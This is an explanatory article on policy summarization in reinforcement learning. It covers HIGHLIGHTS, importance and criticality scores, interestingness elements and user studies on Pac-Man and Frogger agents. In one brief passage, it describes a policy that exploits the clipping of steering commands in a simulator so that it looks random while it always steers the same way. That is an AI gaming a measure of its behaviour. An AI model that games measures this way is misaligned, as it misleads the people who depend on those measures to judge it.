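# Policy summarization: conveying an agent's strategy through selected examples of its behavior

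## What a policy summary is and how it is chosen

A policy summary is a small collection of examples of an agent's behavior, meant to show a person how the agent acts in general. The agent may be a robot, a car's driving system, a game-playing program or a system that recommends medical treatment. Each example shows a situation the agent met and what it did there, often as a short video clip. Most of the research concerns agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually learns which actions earn the most. This training does not produce a readable account of how the agent behaves.

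In *Agent Strategy Summarization*, Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2018) listed the main practical reasons people need some account of an agent's strategy: they may have to choose between interchangeable systems, work alongside an agent such as a surgical robot, or decide how much autonomy to give an agent, including when to step in. For example, a driver who can anticipate where a self-driving car performs badly is readier to take the wheel there.

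Watching everything an agent does is rarely practical. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018), which introduced the summarization problem in its present form, gives the example of a self-driving car that sits in traffic for an hour. Someone watching the recording may give up or stop paying attention and miss the few moments that matter. Listing the agent's action for every possible situation is also impractical. A driving system's situation depends on speed, weather, road conditions and many sensor readings, and even an experienced driver has never considered most of the combinations. The paper compares its solution to the highlight videos that sports scouting agencies prepare. Those videos tend to favor a player's successes, but a policy summary should show the agent in situations of interest whether it does well or badly.

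### States, actions and values

A *state* is a description of the agent's situation at one moment. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, it includes the positions of the player, the ghosts and the remaining pellets. An *action* is a move the agent can make in that state, and the *policy* is the rule it uses to pick one. A policy may specify one action for each state or assign each action a probability. A *trajectory* is a sequence of consecutive states together with the actions the agent took in them.

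After each action the agent receives a *reward*, a number the designer defines to express the task. The agent aims to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards usually discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the reward once for every step of delay. States, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of such tasks.

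The *action value*, or Q-value, is the future reward the agent expects if it takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards. For an agent that always takes the best action, Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual recursive form:

Q(s, a) = r + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, b)

Here r is the immediate reward for action a in state s, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, P is the probability of each, and the maximum runs over the actions b available in s′. The value of an action is therefore its immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the best continuation. During training the agent has only estimates of these values, and a poorly trained agent's estimates may be inaccurate.

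A hypothetical warehouse robot carries boxes and can take three actions. It encounters four kinds of state and always takes the action with the highest value.

| State | Share of steps | Forward | Turn | Stop | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open corridor | 70% | 9.0 | 8.8 | 8.7 | Forward |
| Junction | 20% | 6.0 | 8.0 | 5.5 | Turn |
| Person in path | 8% | -10.0 | 7.9 | 8.0 | Stop |
| Top of stairs | 2% | -10.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | Turn |

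In the open corridor, the robot's choice of action hardly matters. It loses only 0.3 by stopping there, since it can drive on a moment later. When a person is in its path, it loses 18 by driving forward instead of stopping. But turning would be almost as good as stopping, so a slight change in the estimates would make the robot steer around people instead of waiting for them. At the top of the stairs, the robot turns away.

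The last column is this robot's entire policy, so nobody would need a summary of it. A real robot would face many variants of each situation, with different loads, lighting and people, so its table would have millions of rows.

### The formal selection problem

Amir and Amir start from *execution traces*, which are recordings of the agent at work, and choose a set T = ⟨t₁, …, tₖ⟩ of k trajectories from them. Each trajectory consists of l consecutive states with the actions taken in them, ⟨(sᵢ, aᵢ), …, (sᵢ₊ₗ₋₁, aᵢ₊ₗ₋₁)⟩. They use trajectories instead of single states because a viewer often learns little from an isolated action, such as one second of a car driving. The number k is the summary budget, which limits the time and effort required of the viewer. In their experiments with Ms. Pac-Man, the summary held five trajectories of 40 states each, drawn from 50 simulated games.

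Another formulation, in *Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019), defines the summary as a set of single state-action pairs. It allows either a fixed budget or a search for the smallest summary that meets some guarantee, such as covering every region of the state space. With a fixed budget, the viewer knows how long the review will take but not how much of the agent's behavior it will cover. A summary that must guarantee coverage has no set length, and in a large state space it could become too long for anyone to watch.

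Both versions leave open what makes one set of examples better than another. The *selection rule* determines this, and methods differ mostly in which rule they use. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz et al., 2019) divides the rules into two families. The first consists of heuristics that favor states that seem important or that differ from each other. The second, which borrows from machine teaching, starts from a model of how the viewer will reason and looks for the k examples from which such a viewer would best reconstruct the policy.

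A summary needs a rule for choosing examples because the obvious defaults work badly. Suppose someone records 1,000 steps of the warehouse robot and wants to show four of them, which can be chosen in about 41 billion ways. Picking four steps at random gives a 24 percent chance of seeing nothing but open corridor and a 92 percent chance of missing the stairs. It would take 35 random steps to have a better than even chance of seeing the stairs. Amir and Amir used two baselines, random choice and showing the first k trajectories the agent produced. The second imitates a person who watches from the start until time runs out.

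### The whole policy and the single decision

Much of the work on explaining artificial agents deals with one decision at a time. Researchers call these explanations *local*, and call explanations of the whole policy *global*. Amir and colleagues illustrate the difference in their 2019 framework with a system that prescribes treatment. A local explanation would explain why the system chose a particular drug for a particular patient, while a global summary would show a range of patients and the treatment the system would choose for each. People tend to ask for a local explanation after the decision, but want a global summary before they rely on the agent.

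Huber, Weitz and colleagues point out in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* that each kind of explanation can help supply information that the other lacks. A local explanation shows what information the agent used in one situation, but not how it behaves elsewhere. In the warehouse, an explanation of why the robot stopped for a worker would not help predict what it does at the stairs. A summary might show the robot turning away from the stairs, but the viewer could not tell whether it had detected the edge or was following a map with the stairs marked on it. If it was following the map, it may behave very differently in a building whose map is out of date.

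Some researchers hesitate to call a summary an explanation. Sequeira and Gervasio state that their visual summaries are not explanations, although they help users interpret what the agent does. Lage and colleagues cite a definition from the social sciences, under which an explanation gives causes and answers a why-question, and they describe policy summarization as a non-causal description of behavior. The distinction matters in practice because two agents with quite different reasons for acting could produce the same summary.

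Summaries are also only one kind of global account. *A Survey of Global Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Amitai and Amir, 2024) distinguishes demonstrations of the policy, which include summaries, from readable representations of the policy or its environment and from sets of logical rules. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers up to 2024 and counts 88 works on readable policies, such as decision trees, and 29 on policy summaries. Of those 29, 13 present sequences of behavior, eight present critical states and two compare policies. The remaining six measure how much each feature of a state contributes to the agent's choices. These are summaries in a looser sense, because the viewer sees charts of feature scores instead of examples.

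A decision tree specifies an action for every state, but it only approximates the agent's behavior unless the designer restricts the agent to that form from the start. A policy summary shows the agent's real actions, but the viewer has to guess what the agent would do in any state the summary leaves out.

### From recorded runs to a viewer's expectations

In 2018, Amir and colleagues proposed dividing the task into three components. State extraction picks the situations to show, world-state representation turns the agent's internal data into something a person can recognize, and the interface lets the user review the result and ask for more. Their proposal was a research agenda, not a tested system, but most later methods fit it. In practice, the work has five stages: the method builds a pool of recorded runs, scores its contents, selects from it within the budget, and presents the selection,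 and the viewer then generalizes from it.

The first stage is to record a *simulation pool* of the agent's behavior. In *IxDRL*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2023) run the trained agent repeatedly from different starting conditions. At every step they record what it observed, what it did and what reward it got, along with internal quantities such as the value it assigned to the state. Huber and colleagues recorded 10,000 steps for each of three Ms. Pac-Man agents. The summary can only include situations from the pool, so it can't show stairs if the simulated warehouse has none.

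What a summary shows also depends on when the agent's behavior was recorded. In *Know your Trajectory*, Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025) collected trajectories throughout training, mixing clumsy early attempts with good later ones. They scored every state-action pair and ranked the trajectories by their average scores. In a simulated moon landing, the top five earned an average reward of 207 in 319 steps. From the same pool, an older score, based only on the gap between the best and worst action values, ranked highest five trajectories that averaged 117 and ran to the limit of 1,000 steps. But the researchers wanted to find the best trajectories rather than show typical behavior, and a run from the middle of training shows a policy that the agent has since abandoned. They noted that most trajectories from a fully trained agent were nearly identical in quality and that ranking them gave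 less insight. Amir and Amir generated their summaries after training had ended, so their clips reflect the final policy.

Scoring assigns a number to each state or trajectory in the pool. HIGHLIGHTS, the algorithm of Amir and Amir, scores a state by how much the choice of action matters there. The possible scores depend on how the agent was trained, because some methods produce action values and others produce only a probability for each action. Sequeira and Gervasio had an agent that produced only probabilities, so they used the gap between probabilities instead of the gap between values. Amir and colleagues also suggest using information from outside the agent, by having volunteers each program their own strategy for the same task. The points where their programs branch would show which distinctions people consider important. This could help with a weak agent, whose own estimates may miss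 the situations a person would worry about.

The simplest way to fill the budget is to take the top k scores, but neighboring moments of one incident tend to score alike, so a single near-collision could take up the whole summary. Amir and Amir therefore required a gap of 50 states between trajectories. In their 2019 framework, Amir and colleagues also want the summary to cover the states likely to interest the user, stay short, suit the user's purpose and convey context, such as how likely each state is. These demands can conflict. Four clips of the warehouse robot, one for each kind of state, would cover everything, but without the percentages a viewer might think the robot spends as much time at the stairs as in the corridor.

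The way to present the selected examples depends on the agent. Video suits a robot or a car. For a program that gives investment advice, Amir and colleagues suggest plots of financial trends with the program's actions listed beside them. The raw state often needs translation. A search-and-rescue robot works from low-level sensor data, but its operator would find a map and the likelihood of collapse in each area more useful. Huber and colleagues showed five chosen states per agent, each with the ten states before and after it for context. Amir and Amir removed the game score from their clips so that viewers would judge the agent by its behavior.

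In the last stage, the viewer has to work out from a handful of examples what the agent would do everywhere else. Lage and colleagues describe two ways of doing so. A viewer may infer what the agent is trying to achieve and then reason about how it would pursue that goal in a new state, or may simply expect the agent to repeat what it did in the most similar state shown. Suppose a summary of the warehouse robot has two clips, one of it driving down a corridor and one of it stopping for a person, and the viewer has to predict what it will do at the edge of the stairs. Someone who reasons from goals might conclude that the robot avoids harm and will not drive over the edge, but not know whether it will stop or turn. Someone who reasons from similarity might see a clear path with nobody in it and expect the robot to drive forward. This second prediction is dangerously wrong and the first is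 roughly right, because the robot turns at the stairs.

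## Choosing states by how much the agent's action matters

Random clips would usually miss the top of the stairs, because the warehouse robot spends few of its steps there. A summary can include such rare states by selecting those where a wrong action would greatly reduce the agent's expected reward. The agent's own action values give an estimate of that reduction, so nobody has to label dangerous situations by hand.

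### The importance score and where it came from

Amir and Amir define the importance of a state s as the difference between the highest and the lowest value among the actions available there:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

A state scores zero if all its actions have the same value, because the agent loses nothing whichever one it takes. A driver who misses a turn in a city may lose almost no time, since the next turn leads to the same place. Missing a highway exit can cause a long delay, so the decision to exit scores higher.

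The formula is older than policy summaries. Clouse introduced it in a 1996 doctoral thesis as a rough measure of how confident a learning agent was in a given state. In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) used it to decide when a trained teacher agent should advise a student agent learning the same task. The teacher watches the student and can suggest an action only a fixed number of times. They limited the advice mainly because they hoped such teachers would one day instruct people, who have limited patience and attention. Under their rule, called *importance advising*, the teacher suggests an action only when I(s) reaches a threshold t. They calculated I(s) from the teacher's action values because the student's were still changing.

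In their Pac-Man experiments, the teacher could make 1,000 suggestions, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. A baseline teacher used all of them on the first 1,000 states the student met. This baseline and importance advising produced significantly different learning curves in four of the six pairings of teacher and student. When the teacher and student were the same type of agent, importance advising was slightly but consistently better. A teacher that knew the student's intended action, and stepped in only when it was wrong, did better still. A teacher that considers only importance wastes advice on states where the student was already going to act correctly. A summary can waste clips in the same way. If the viewer already assumes that the warehouse robot stops for people, they learn little from a clip of it stopping, even though the clip scores high on importance.

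The best threshold in the Pac-Man experiments varied from 20 to 250, depending on the pairing. The score has the same units as the reward, so no single threshold suits every agent. A summary with a fixed budget avoids this problem because it uses the k states with the highest scores. Multiplying every reward by ten would multiply every score by ten without changing their order.

### Other ways to measure importance

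Huber and colleagues replaced the lowest action value in the formula with the second highest. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) uses the same score and explains why. The Atari version of Ms. Pac-Man accepts nine actions, including four diagonal moves, but the game turns each diagonal move into an ordinary one. The trained agents often ignored these redundant actions and gave them low values in every state. The lowest value therefore revealed little about the state, but the gap between the two highest values was still informative.

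Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, start from a yes-or-no question: is a state critical or not? Informally, a state is critical if the agent greatly prefers a small set of actions over all the others. They give two formal definitions. The first compares the best action with the average of all the actions, where |A| is the number of actions and t is again a threshold:

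max Q(s, a) − (1/|A|) · Σ Q(s, a) > t

The left side is what the agent would lose, on average, if it picked one action at random instead of the best one.

Under the second definition, a state is critical if the *entropy* of the policy's action probabilities is below a threshold. No action values are needed. Entropy is zero when the agent always takes the same action in a state, and highest when all actions are equally likely. The definition fails for an agent that never varies its action in a given state, because entropy is then zero everywhere and every state counts as critical. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their agents with a method that rewards random behavior as well as success at the task. Such an agent learns to act randomly where the choice of action makes little difference and consistently where it matters.

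In practice, they found the definition based on action values more reliable, because a policy can learn to raise its entropy by exploiting quirks of the environment. For example, a simulator may clip steering commands, treating any command beyond a limit as the limit itself. The policy can then vary its commands beyond that limit and look random while always steering the same way.

The table below shows all four measures for the warehouse robot. The robot always takes its highest-valued action, so the entropy column uses a variant that takes each action with a probability proportional to e raised to the action's value. Important states have high numbers in the first three columns and low numbers in the last.

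| State | Best minus worst | Best minus second best | Best minus average | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open corridor | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.17 | 1.09 |
| Junction | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.50 | 0.59 |
| Person in path | 18.0 | 0.1 | 6.03 | 0.69 |
| Top of stairs | 16.0 | 4.0 | 6.67 | 0.09 |

The state with a person in the robot's path ranks first when states are scored by the gap between the best and worst actions, but last when they are scored by the gap between the best and second-best. The first gap is large because the worst action is hitting the person, while the second is small because stopping and turning are almost equally good for the robot. At the stairs, both gaps are large because turning away is clearly better than stopping, and stopping is far better than driving over the edge.

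The average falls between these two extremes. One disastrous action out of three lowers the average a lot, so the person and the stairs both score above 6. Any threshold between 1.5 and 6 would make both critical and leave out the junction and the corridor. Entropy ranks the person below the junction because, in the state with the person, the robot is almost equally likely to stop or turn.

These differences would decide what a viewer sees. Suppose the robot's recordings contain 50,000 steps, about 4,000 of them with a person in the path and 1,000 at the stairs, and the scores vary only a little around the values in the table. A five-clip summary of the steps with the highest ranges would show only encounters with people, while one of the steps with the largest gaps would show only stairs. A warehouse worker who watched the second summary would never see the robot meet a person, and might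 care whether it stops or swerves even though the robot's reward is nearly the same for both. All four scores measure importance by the reward the robot's designer chose, which may not reflect what matters to the people around it.

The choice of score also depends on whether the agent's actions are discrete or continuous. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) reports that the earlier summary methods it reviews commonly rely on a discrete set of actions. A car can steer at any angle within its limits, so its second-best angle is usually a tiny fraction of a degree from its best, and the difference in value between the two is close to zero in every state. For a simulated car of this kind, Huang and colleagues divided the steering range into 200 angles and compared the value of the best angle with the average value, which changes little if the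 divisions become finer. The entropy definition works for continuous actions without this step.

Importance scores are also used outside summaries. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in a survey also titled *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describe VIPER, a method that trains decision trees to imitate a policy. It favors training examples from states whose value is far above the value of their worst action. For an agent that always takes the best action, this gap equals I(s).

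### What the choice of critical states reveals

Huang and colleagues want the viewer to judge both which states the agent treats as critical and what it does in them. Their example is a self-driving car whose critical states include red lights, a pedestrian on a crosswalk and an empty crosswalk. One potential passenger might refuse to ride because the car treats an empty crosswalk as critical when there is no need to stop there. Another might accept the ride but notice that the list doesn't include a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, and be ready to take over if that happens.

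They distinguish three kinds of error that a viewer could find in this way. The agent may treat a non-critical state as critical, fail to recognize a critical state, or recognize a critical state but take the wrong action in it. A viewer who finds any of these errors before the agent goes into use can reject it. If the viewer accepts the agent and supervises it, the list helps them decide when to take control. They should do so in states that they consider critical but the agent does not. In states that they don't consider critical, any action is acceptable, and in states that both consider critical, they have already seen and approved what the agent does. In a later driving study, participants who had seen critical states took control more often from the worse of two policies.

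But a missing state is hard to interpret. If a ten-state summary doesn't include a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, that state may not be critical under the car's policy, or it may be critical but score lower than the ten shown. Huang and colleagues recognize that viewers have to generalize correctly from the states shown to find such omissions, and they consider this burden the main drawback of their approach.

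### How HIGHLIGHTS builds a summary

The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm turns the range score into a set of clips while the agent is running. With the settings Amir and Amir used for Ms. Pac-Man, it works as follows:

1. The program starts a simulated game and lets the agent play. It keeps the 40 most recent states and actions in memory and drops the oldest whenever a new one arrives.
2. At each step, it calculates I(s) from the agent's action values.
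3. If the summary has fewer than five clips, the program accepts the state. Once the summary is full, it accepts the state only if its score is higher than the lowest score in the summary, and it discards the clip with that lowest score. A *priority queue*, a list that keeps its lowest-scoring item ready for removal, makes this comparison fast.
4. After accepting a state, the program waits ten more steps and then saves the 40 states in memory as the clip.
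5. It does not consider another state until 50 steps after the one it accepted, so that clips do not overlap.
6. It repeats the process for 50 games. The five clips left at the end are the summary.

Each clip therefore contains the 29 states before the important one, the important state itself and the ten states after it. The viewer sees how the agent got into the situation and how it came out of it.

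The waiting period in step 5 can keep the most dangerous moment of an incident out of the summary. Suppose a ghost closes in on Ms. Pac-Man and the score climbs from 150 to 400 over 30 steps, while the weakest clip in the summary has a score of 140. The program accepts the first of these states and saves the clip ten steps later. The most dangerous moment comes 20 steps after that, while the program is still ignoring new states. This becomes less likely as the summary fills with high-scoring clips, because the program then accepts a state only near the peak of an incident.

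Amir and Amir selected clips during play because this takes less time and memory than storing every game. Their algorithm could also run while an agent is still learning, without using extra time or memory. They noted that it could easily work on stored recordings instead, and Huber and colleagues later adapted it to do so. With the whole recording, a program can find the peak of each incident before placing the clip.

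### Keeping the clips different from each other

HIGHLIGHTS scores each state separately, so if one kind of situation always produces the highest scores, all five clips may show it, as with the people in the warehouse. The 50-step interval prevents two clips of the same incident, but not five clips of similar incidents.

To address this, Amir and Amir developed a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. When a new state arrives, the variant finds the most similar state in the summary and replaces its clip with the new state's only if the new state scores higher.

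For example, suppose the warehouse summary contains two clips of people, scoring 18.0 and 17.4, one of the stairs, scoring 16.0, and one of a junction, scoring 2.5. The robot then meets another person, in a state that scores 17.6. HIGHLIGHTS compares this score with the lowest in the summary and replaces the junction clip. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares it with the score of whichever clip of a person is more similar to the new state. It replaces that clip if the clip scored 17.4 and ignores the new state if the clip scored 18.0, so the junction stays in the summary either way.

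The variant needs a measure of how similar two states are. Amir and Amir suggest Euclidean distance when states are described by lists of features. An unsuitable measure can treat very different states as similar. If the robot's features record only the distance to the nearest obstacle, the top of the stairs may look almost identical to an open corridor, since nothing stands in front of the robot in either. The summary would then include only the stairs, which have the higher score, and the viewer would not see the corridor, where the robot spends most of its time.

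HIGHLIGHTS-DIV does not guarantee variety either. Two similar clips that enter the summary early can both stay there, because each new state competes with only one of them. Huang and colleagues dealt with repetition more directly. They recorded 10,000 steps of each driving policy and kept the 10 percent with the highest scores. They sorted these into ten clusters of similar states and showed the most critical state from each. They measured similarity using the output of the last hidden layer of the policy's neural network. This method ensures that every cluster appears in the summary, but it cannot choose any states until the recording is complete.

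### Whether viewers can pick the better agent

Amir and Amir tested whether these summaries help people tell which of two agents plays better. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and the agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants were recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online work platform, and had to pass a quiz on the rules of the game. In each trial, they watched summaries of two agents, both made by the same method, and chose the agent they would want to play on their behalf. Each correct choice earned a ten-cent bonus. Each participant compared all three pairs of agents with three kinds of summary, making nine choices in total.

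The first experiment had 40 participants and compared HIGHLIGHTS with the two baselines, one showing the first five clips of play and the other showing five random clips. The second had 48 new participants. It dropped the first-clips baseline, which had done worst, and added HIGHLIGHTS-DIV.

Amir and Amir report the results as odds ratios. The odds of a correct choice are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and the odds ratio is one method's odds divided by another's. If viewers chose correctly 60 percent of the time with random clips, an odds ratio of 2.38 would mean they chose correctly 78 percent of the time with the other method. Amir and Amir treat ratios between 1.5 and 3 as small effects, those between 3 and 5 as medium and those above 5 as large.

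| Experiment | Comparison | Odds ratio | Pairs of agents with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | HIGHLIGHTS over first clips | 12.09 | All three |
| 1 | HIGHLIGHTS over random clips | 2.38 | 400 and 2,000 games |
| 2 | HIGHLIGHTS over random clips | 3.06 | All three |
| 2 | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV over random clips | 5.15 | All three |
| 2 | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV over HIGHLIGHTS | 4.2 | 200 and 400 games |

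The large advantage of HIGHLIGHTS over the first clips is partly due to that baseline being poor, since it misled viewers about the easiest pair. Random clips are a fairer test, and in the first experiment HIGHLIGHTS beat them significantly only on the pair of medium difficulty. Amir and Amir suggest that the agents trained for 200 and 400 games played so similarly that they would have been hard to tell apart from any summary, while random clips were enough to separate the agents trained for 200 and 2,000 games. In the second experiment, and in the combined data from both, HIGHLIGHTS had an advantage over random clips on every pair.

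HIGHLIGHTS-DIV improved on HIGHLIGHTS only for the hardest pair, the agents trained for 200 and 400 games. Participants often cited particular events to explain their choice. In the more varied HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries, a ghost caught the weaker agent at least once, and the stronger agent ate ghosts. Viewers of the HIGHLIGHTS summaries did worse on this pair than in the first experiment, which might have exaggerated HIGHLIGHTS-DIV's advantage. But the difference remained significant when Amir and Amir added the earlier HIGHLIGHTS data.

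The number of summaries matters more here than the number of participants. Participants could see different random summaries, but each agent apparently had only one HIGHLIGHTS summary and one HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary. If a single clip of Ms. Pac-Man being caught decided the hardest comparison, a summary drawn from another 50 simulated games might have lacked such a clip and produced a smaller gain. The experiments are good evidence that viewers chose better with these particular summaries, but weaker evidence of how much the algorithm would help with a new set of games.

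Participants also rated how helpful the summaries were and tended to prefer HIGHLIGHTS to both baselines. In the first experiment, though, this preference was statistically significant only for the agent trained for 2,000 games. Amir and Amir think this is because that agent, the best one, had more skills to show, such as luring ghosts toward a power pellet before eating it. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. On the medium-difficulty pair in the first experiment, viewers of HIGHLIGHTS summaries were right more often than viewers of random clips but no more confident.

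Results were mixed when Septon and colleagues trained agents with different priorities and asked participants what each agent valued more, such as speed or staying in the right-hand lane. In Ms. Pac-Man, viewers of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries answered significantly better than viewers of randomly sampled clips. In a highway driving simulation, HIGHLIGHTS made no significant difference. Septon and colleagues suspect that the simulation allowed too few distinct behaviors for the choice of clips to matter. They also scored states differently, using the gap between the two best actions in Ms. Pac-Man and the range from best to worst on the highway, so the effect of the environment can't be separated from that of the score.

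### Agents with many actions

Amir and Amir warn that their score may not make sense when an agent has many possible actions, because the agent would never consider the worst one. Suppose, for example, that the warehouse robot gets a fourth action, switching itself off, with a value of −12 in every state. The score becomes 21 in the open corridor, 20 at the junction, 20 with a person in the path and 18 at the top of the stairs. The corridor now ranks first and the stairs last, even though the robot behaves as before. Because the worst value is the same in every state, the score depends only on the value of the best action, so it favors states where things are going well.

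Adding this useless option does not change the gap between the two best actions, but adding a near-duplicate of the best action shrinks it. If the designer splits turning into a left turn and a right turn, worth 6.0 and 5.9 at the stairs, the gap there drops from 4.0 to 0.1. The off switch affects the comparison with the average less. That comparison gives 9.5 for both the person and the stairs, 6.1 for the junction and 5.4 for the corridor. But these scores are much closer together than before, and more useless actions would narrow the differences further.

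Amir and Amir suggest that measuring how widely a state's action values vary, or combining the scores of several agents, could improve the method. Combining scores would also help with poorly trained agents.

Even a better formula would still favor unusual moments. Milani and colleagues observe that importance scores pick out extreme behavior, in states where a poor action could turn out far worse than the best one. This is useful when mistakes have serious consequences, but it doesn't show viewers how the agent's behaviors fit together, especially in complex environments where the chosen clips may be far apart in time. Five clips of the warehouse robot avoiding people and stairs would not show whether it takes a sensible route from one shelf to the next.

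## Choosing states by rarity, surprise, diversity and the viewer's task

Importance scores do little to help someone who wants to know where the warehouse robot hesitates, or how it copes in a part of the building it has rarely visited. Other selection rules rank states by how often the agent visits them, how consistently it acts in them, or how much events differ from its predictions. A few select states based on a decision the viewer has to make.

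### The interestingness elements

Sequeira and Gervasio count how many times the agent visited each state, took each action there, and moved to each next state, both during training and afterwards. They use these counts and the agent's own value estimates to extract *interestingness elements*, types of situation that might help a person judge what the agent can and can't do.

The simplest elements are the states the agent visits most and least often. The frequent ones show its routine, while the rare ones may be places it explored too little or harmful places it learned to avoid. Visit counts alone can't distinguish between these explanations. For example, the top of the stairs would be the warehouse robot's rarest state whether the robot avoids stairs or the building has only one staircase.

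A second pair of elements measures how predictable the agent's choice of action is. If p(a) is the fraction of visits to a state in which the agent took action a, and N is the number of possible actions, the evenness of its choices there is

ξ = −Σ p(a) · ln p(a) / ln N

The measure ξ is the entropy of the agent's past actions in a given state, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose a robot has three actions available. If it met a person 100 times, stopping 50 times and turning 50 times, ξ is 0.63. If it turned 98 times out of 100 at the stairs and tried each of the other actions once, ξ is 0.10. A high value suggests that the agent needs more training or help from a person, while a low value marks a part of the task where it has settled on what to do. Because the counts include training, a high value may also mark a state that the agent found hard to learn but now handles consistently.

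The third pair depends on the value of a state, which is the value of its best action. A *minimum* is a state whose value is no higher than that of any state that can follow it, and a *maximum* is one whose value is no lower. For the warehouse robot, the top of the stairs (6.0) is a minimum and the open corridor (9.0) is a maximum. Minima show how the agent handles bad situations, and maxima show what it has learned to seek. Neither shows how much the choice of action matters. In a minimum, for example, every action may be equally bad.

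The last element is a sequence instead of a single moment. Sequeira and Gervasio build a graph of all the observed transitions. They then use a variant of Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the best path through a network, to find the most likely route from a minimum to each maximum, and pick the maximum with the highest product of likelihood and value. For the robot, the clip might begin at the stairs and end with it driving down a corridor, so the viewer sees it get out of a difficulty.

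They also use a different diversity rule from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which compares a new state only with the most similar one already chosen. When a new clip arrives and the summary is full, their program considers dropping each clip, including the new one. It keeps the set with the highest product of the largest and smallest distances between any two clips. Suppose distance is the difference in game score, the summary holds clips from scores of 0, 10 and 100, and a new clip comes from a score of 60. Keeping the old set gives 100 × 10 = 1,000. Replacing the clip at 10 gives 100 × 40 = 4,000, the highest possible product. The rule tends to remove one of two near-duplicates because they make the smallest distance tiny.

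### What viewers learned about three Frogger agents

Sequeira and Gervasio tested the elements with the video game Frogger, in which a player guides frogs across a busy road and then over a river on logs. They trained three agents with deliberately different abilities. The first could see cars at a well-chosen distance and reached level 4.6 on average. The second saw cars from much farther away, which made it so cautious that it often ran out of moves, and it averaged level 2.0. The third received a penalty of 10,000 for drowning, compared with 200 for the others, and it never entered the river or got past level 1.

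The study had 82 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk. The analysis covered 77 of them, leaving out those who did badly on a quiz about the game or rushed the survey. There were 11 kinds of summary, most with four clips of about five seconds each. Each participant saw six randomly chosen kinds, each showing all three agents side by side. Participants thought the agents were human players. They said where each player spent its time, where it needed practice, whether it could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help.

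The table shows how much viewers' relative ratings of the three agents differed from the agents' actual records, which were the average level reached and the number of lives lost per game. Zero is a perfect match and 1 is the greatest possible mismatch.

| Summary | Reaching advanced levels | Needing help |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent states | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent states | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Half frequent, half infrequent | 0.06 | 0.06 |
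| Maxima | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Minima | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Half maxima, half minima | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Certain | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Uncertain | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Half certain, half uncertain | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| One clip of each element | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One sequence from minimum to maximum | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Showing only frequent states or only infrequent states misled viewers badly on one question each, but a mixture of the two did well on both. Showing only minima made the agents look equally incompetent. Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that a summary should show both good and bad moments. Clips of states where the agent was certain what to do complicate this conclusion. They did slightly better than most of the mixtures here, but gave viewers a poor idea of where the over-cautious agent spent its time (a divergence of 0.70, against 0.30 for the mixture of frequent and infrequent states).

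More variety did not always help. Summaries with one clip of each element had six clips, the most in the study, yet they led to poor judgments and the lowest confidence. Sequeira and Gervasio suspect that the mix of clips confused viewers, and that viewers underrated the agents because half the clips showed rare or uncertain moments. Viewers were most confident after watching a single sequence.

No summary seemed to convey the limits of the agent that avoided water, but the scoring probably exaggerates this failure. The study assumed that an agent needed practice in the regions where it died. This agent never died in the river because it never went in, so viewers who correctly said that it needed practice there scored worse.

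### Surprise and unfamiliarity in deep reinforcement learning

Counting visits works only if states recur, and an agent that plays from screen images may never see exactly the same image twice. The Frogger system was limited to *tabular* agents, which store a separate value for each state. *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio, 2022) adapted the approach to neural-network agents, and Sequeira and Gervasio extended it to seven measures the following year. Each measure scores every step of a recording, nominally between −1 and 1.

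One of them, *incongruity*, captures surprise. It compares what the agent expected in the previous state with what it then received:

r + γ · V(current state) − V(previous state)

Here r is the reward and V the value of a state. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the warehouse robot receives no reward as it leaves a junction worth 8.0. If it enters a corridor worth 9.0, the result is 0.1, so events went almost exactly as expected. If it ends up at the top of the stairs instead, the result is −2.6. The program divides the result by the range of rewards observed in the task. In a combat scenario in the strategy game StarCraft II, incongruity was high when either side received reinforcements.

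*Familiarity* replaces the count of visits. Several networks, each trained on a different sample of the agent's experience, predict what will happen next, and a state is familiar if their predictions agree. Calculating familiarity requires an agent that learns to predict its environment. Of the three agents Sequeira and Gervasio studied, only a simulated one-legged hopping robot did, so they could not calculate familiarity for the other two.

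A viewer could also easily misread the hopping robot's uncertainty. Its average confidence was very low, at −0.8, but its confidence in moving its foot joint rose to about 0.3 as it prepared to jump and was lowest in mid-air, where moving the foot has little effect. The agent may therefore score as uncertain either because it doesn't know what to do or because its actions will make little difference. A summary of its least confident moments could consist mostly of moments when its actions make little difference.

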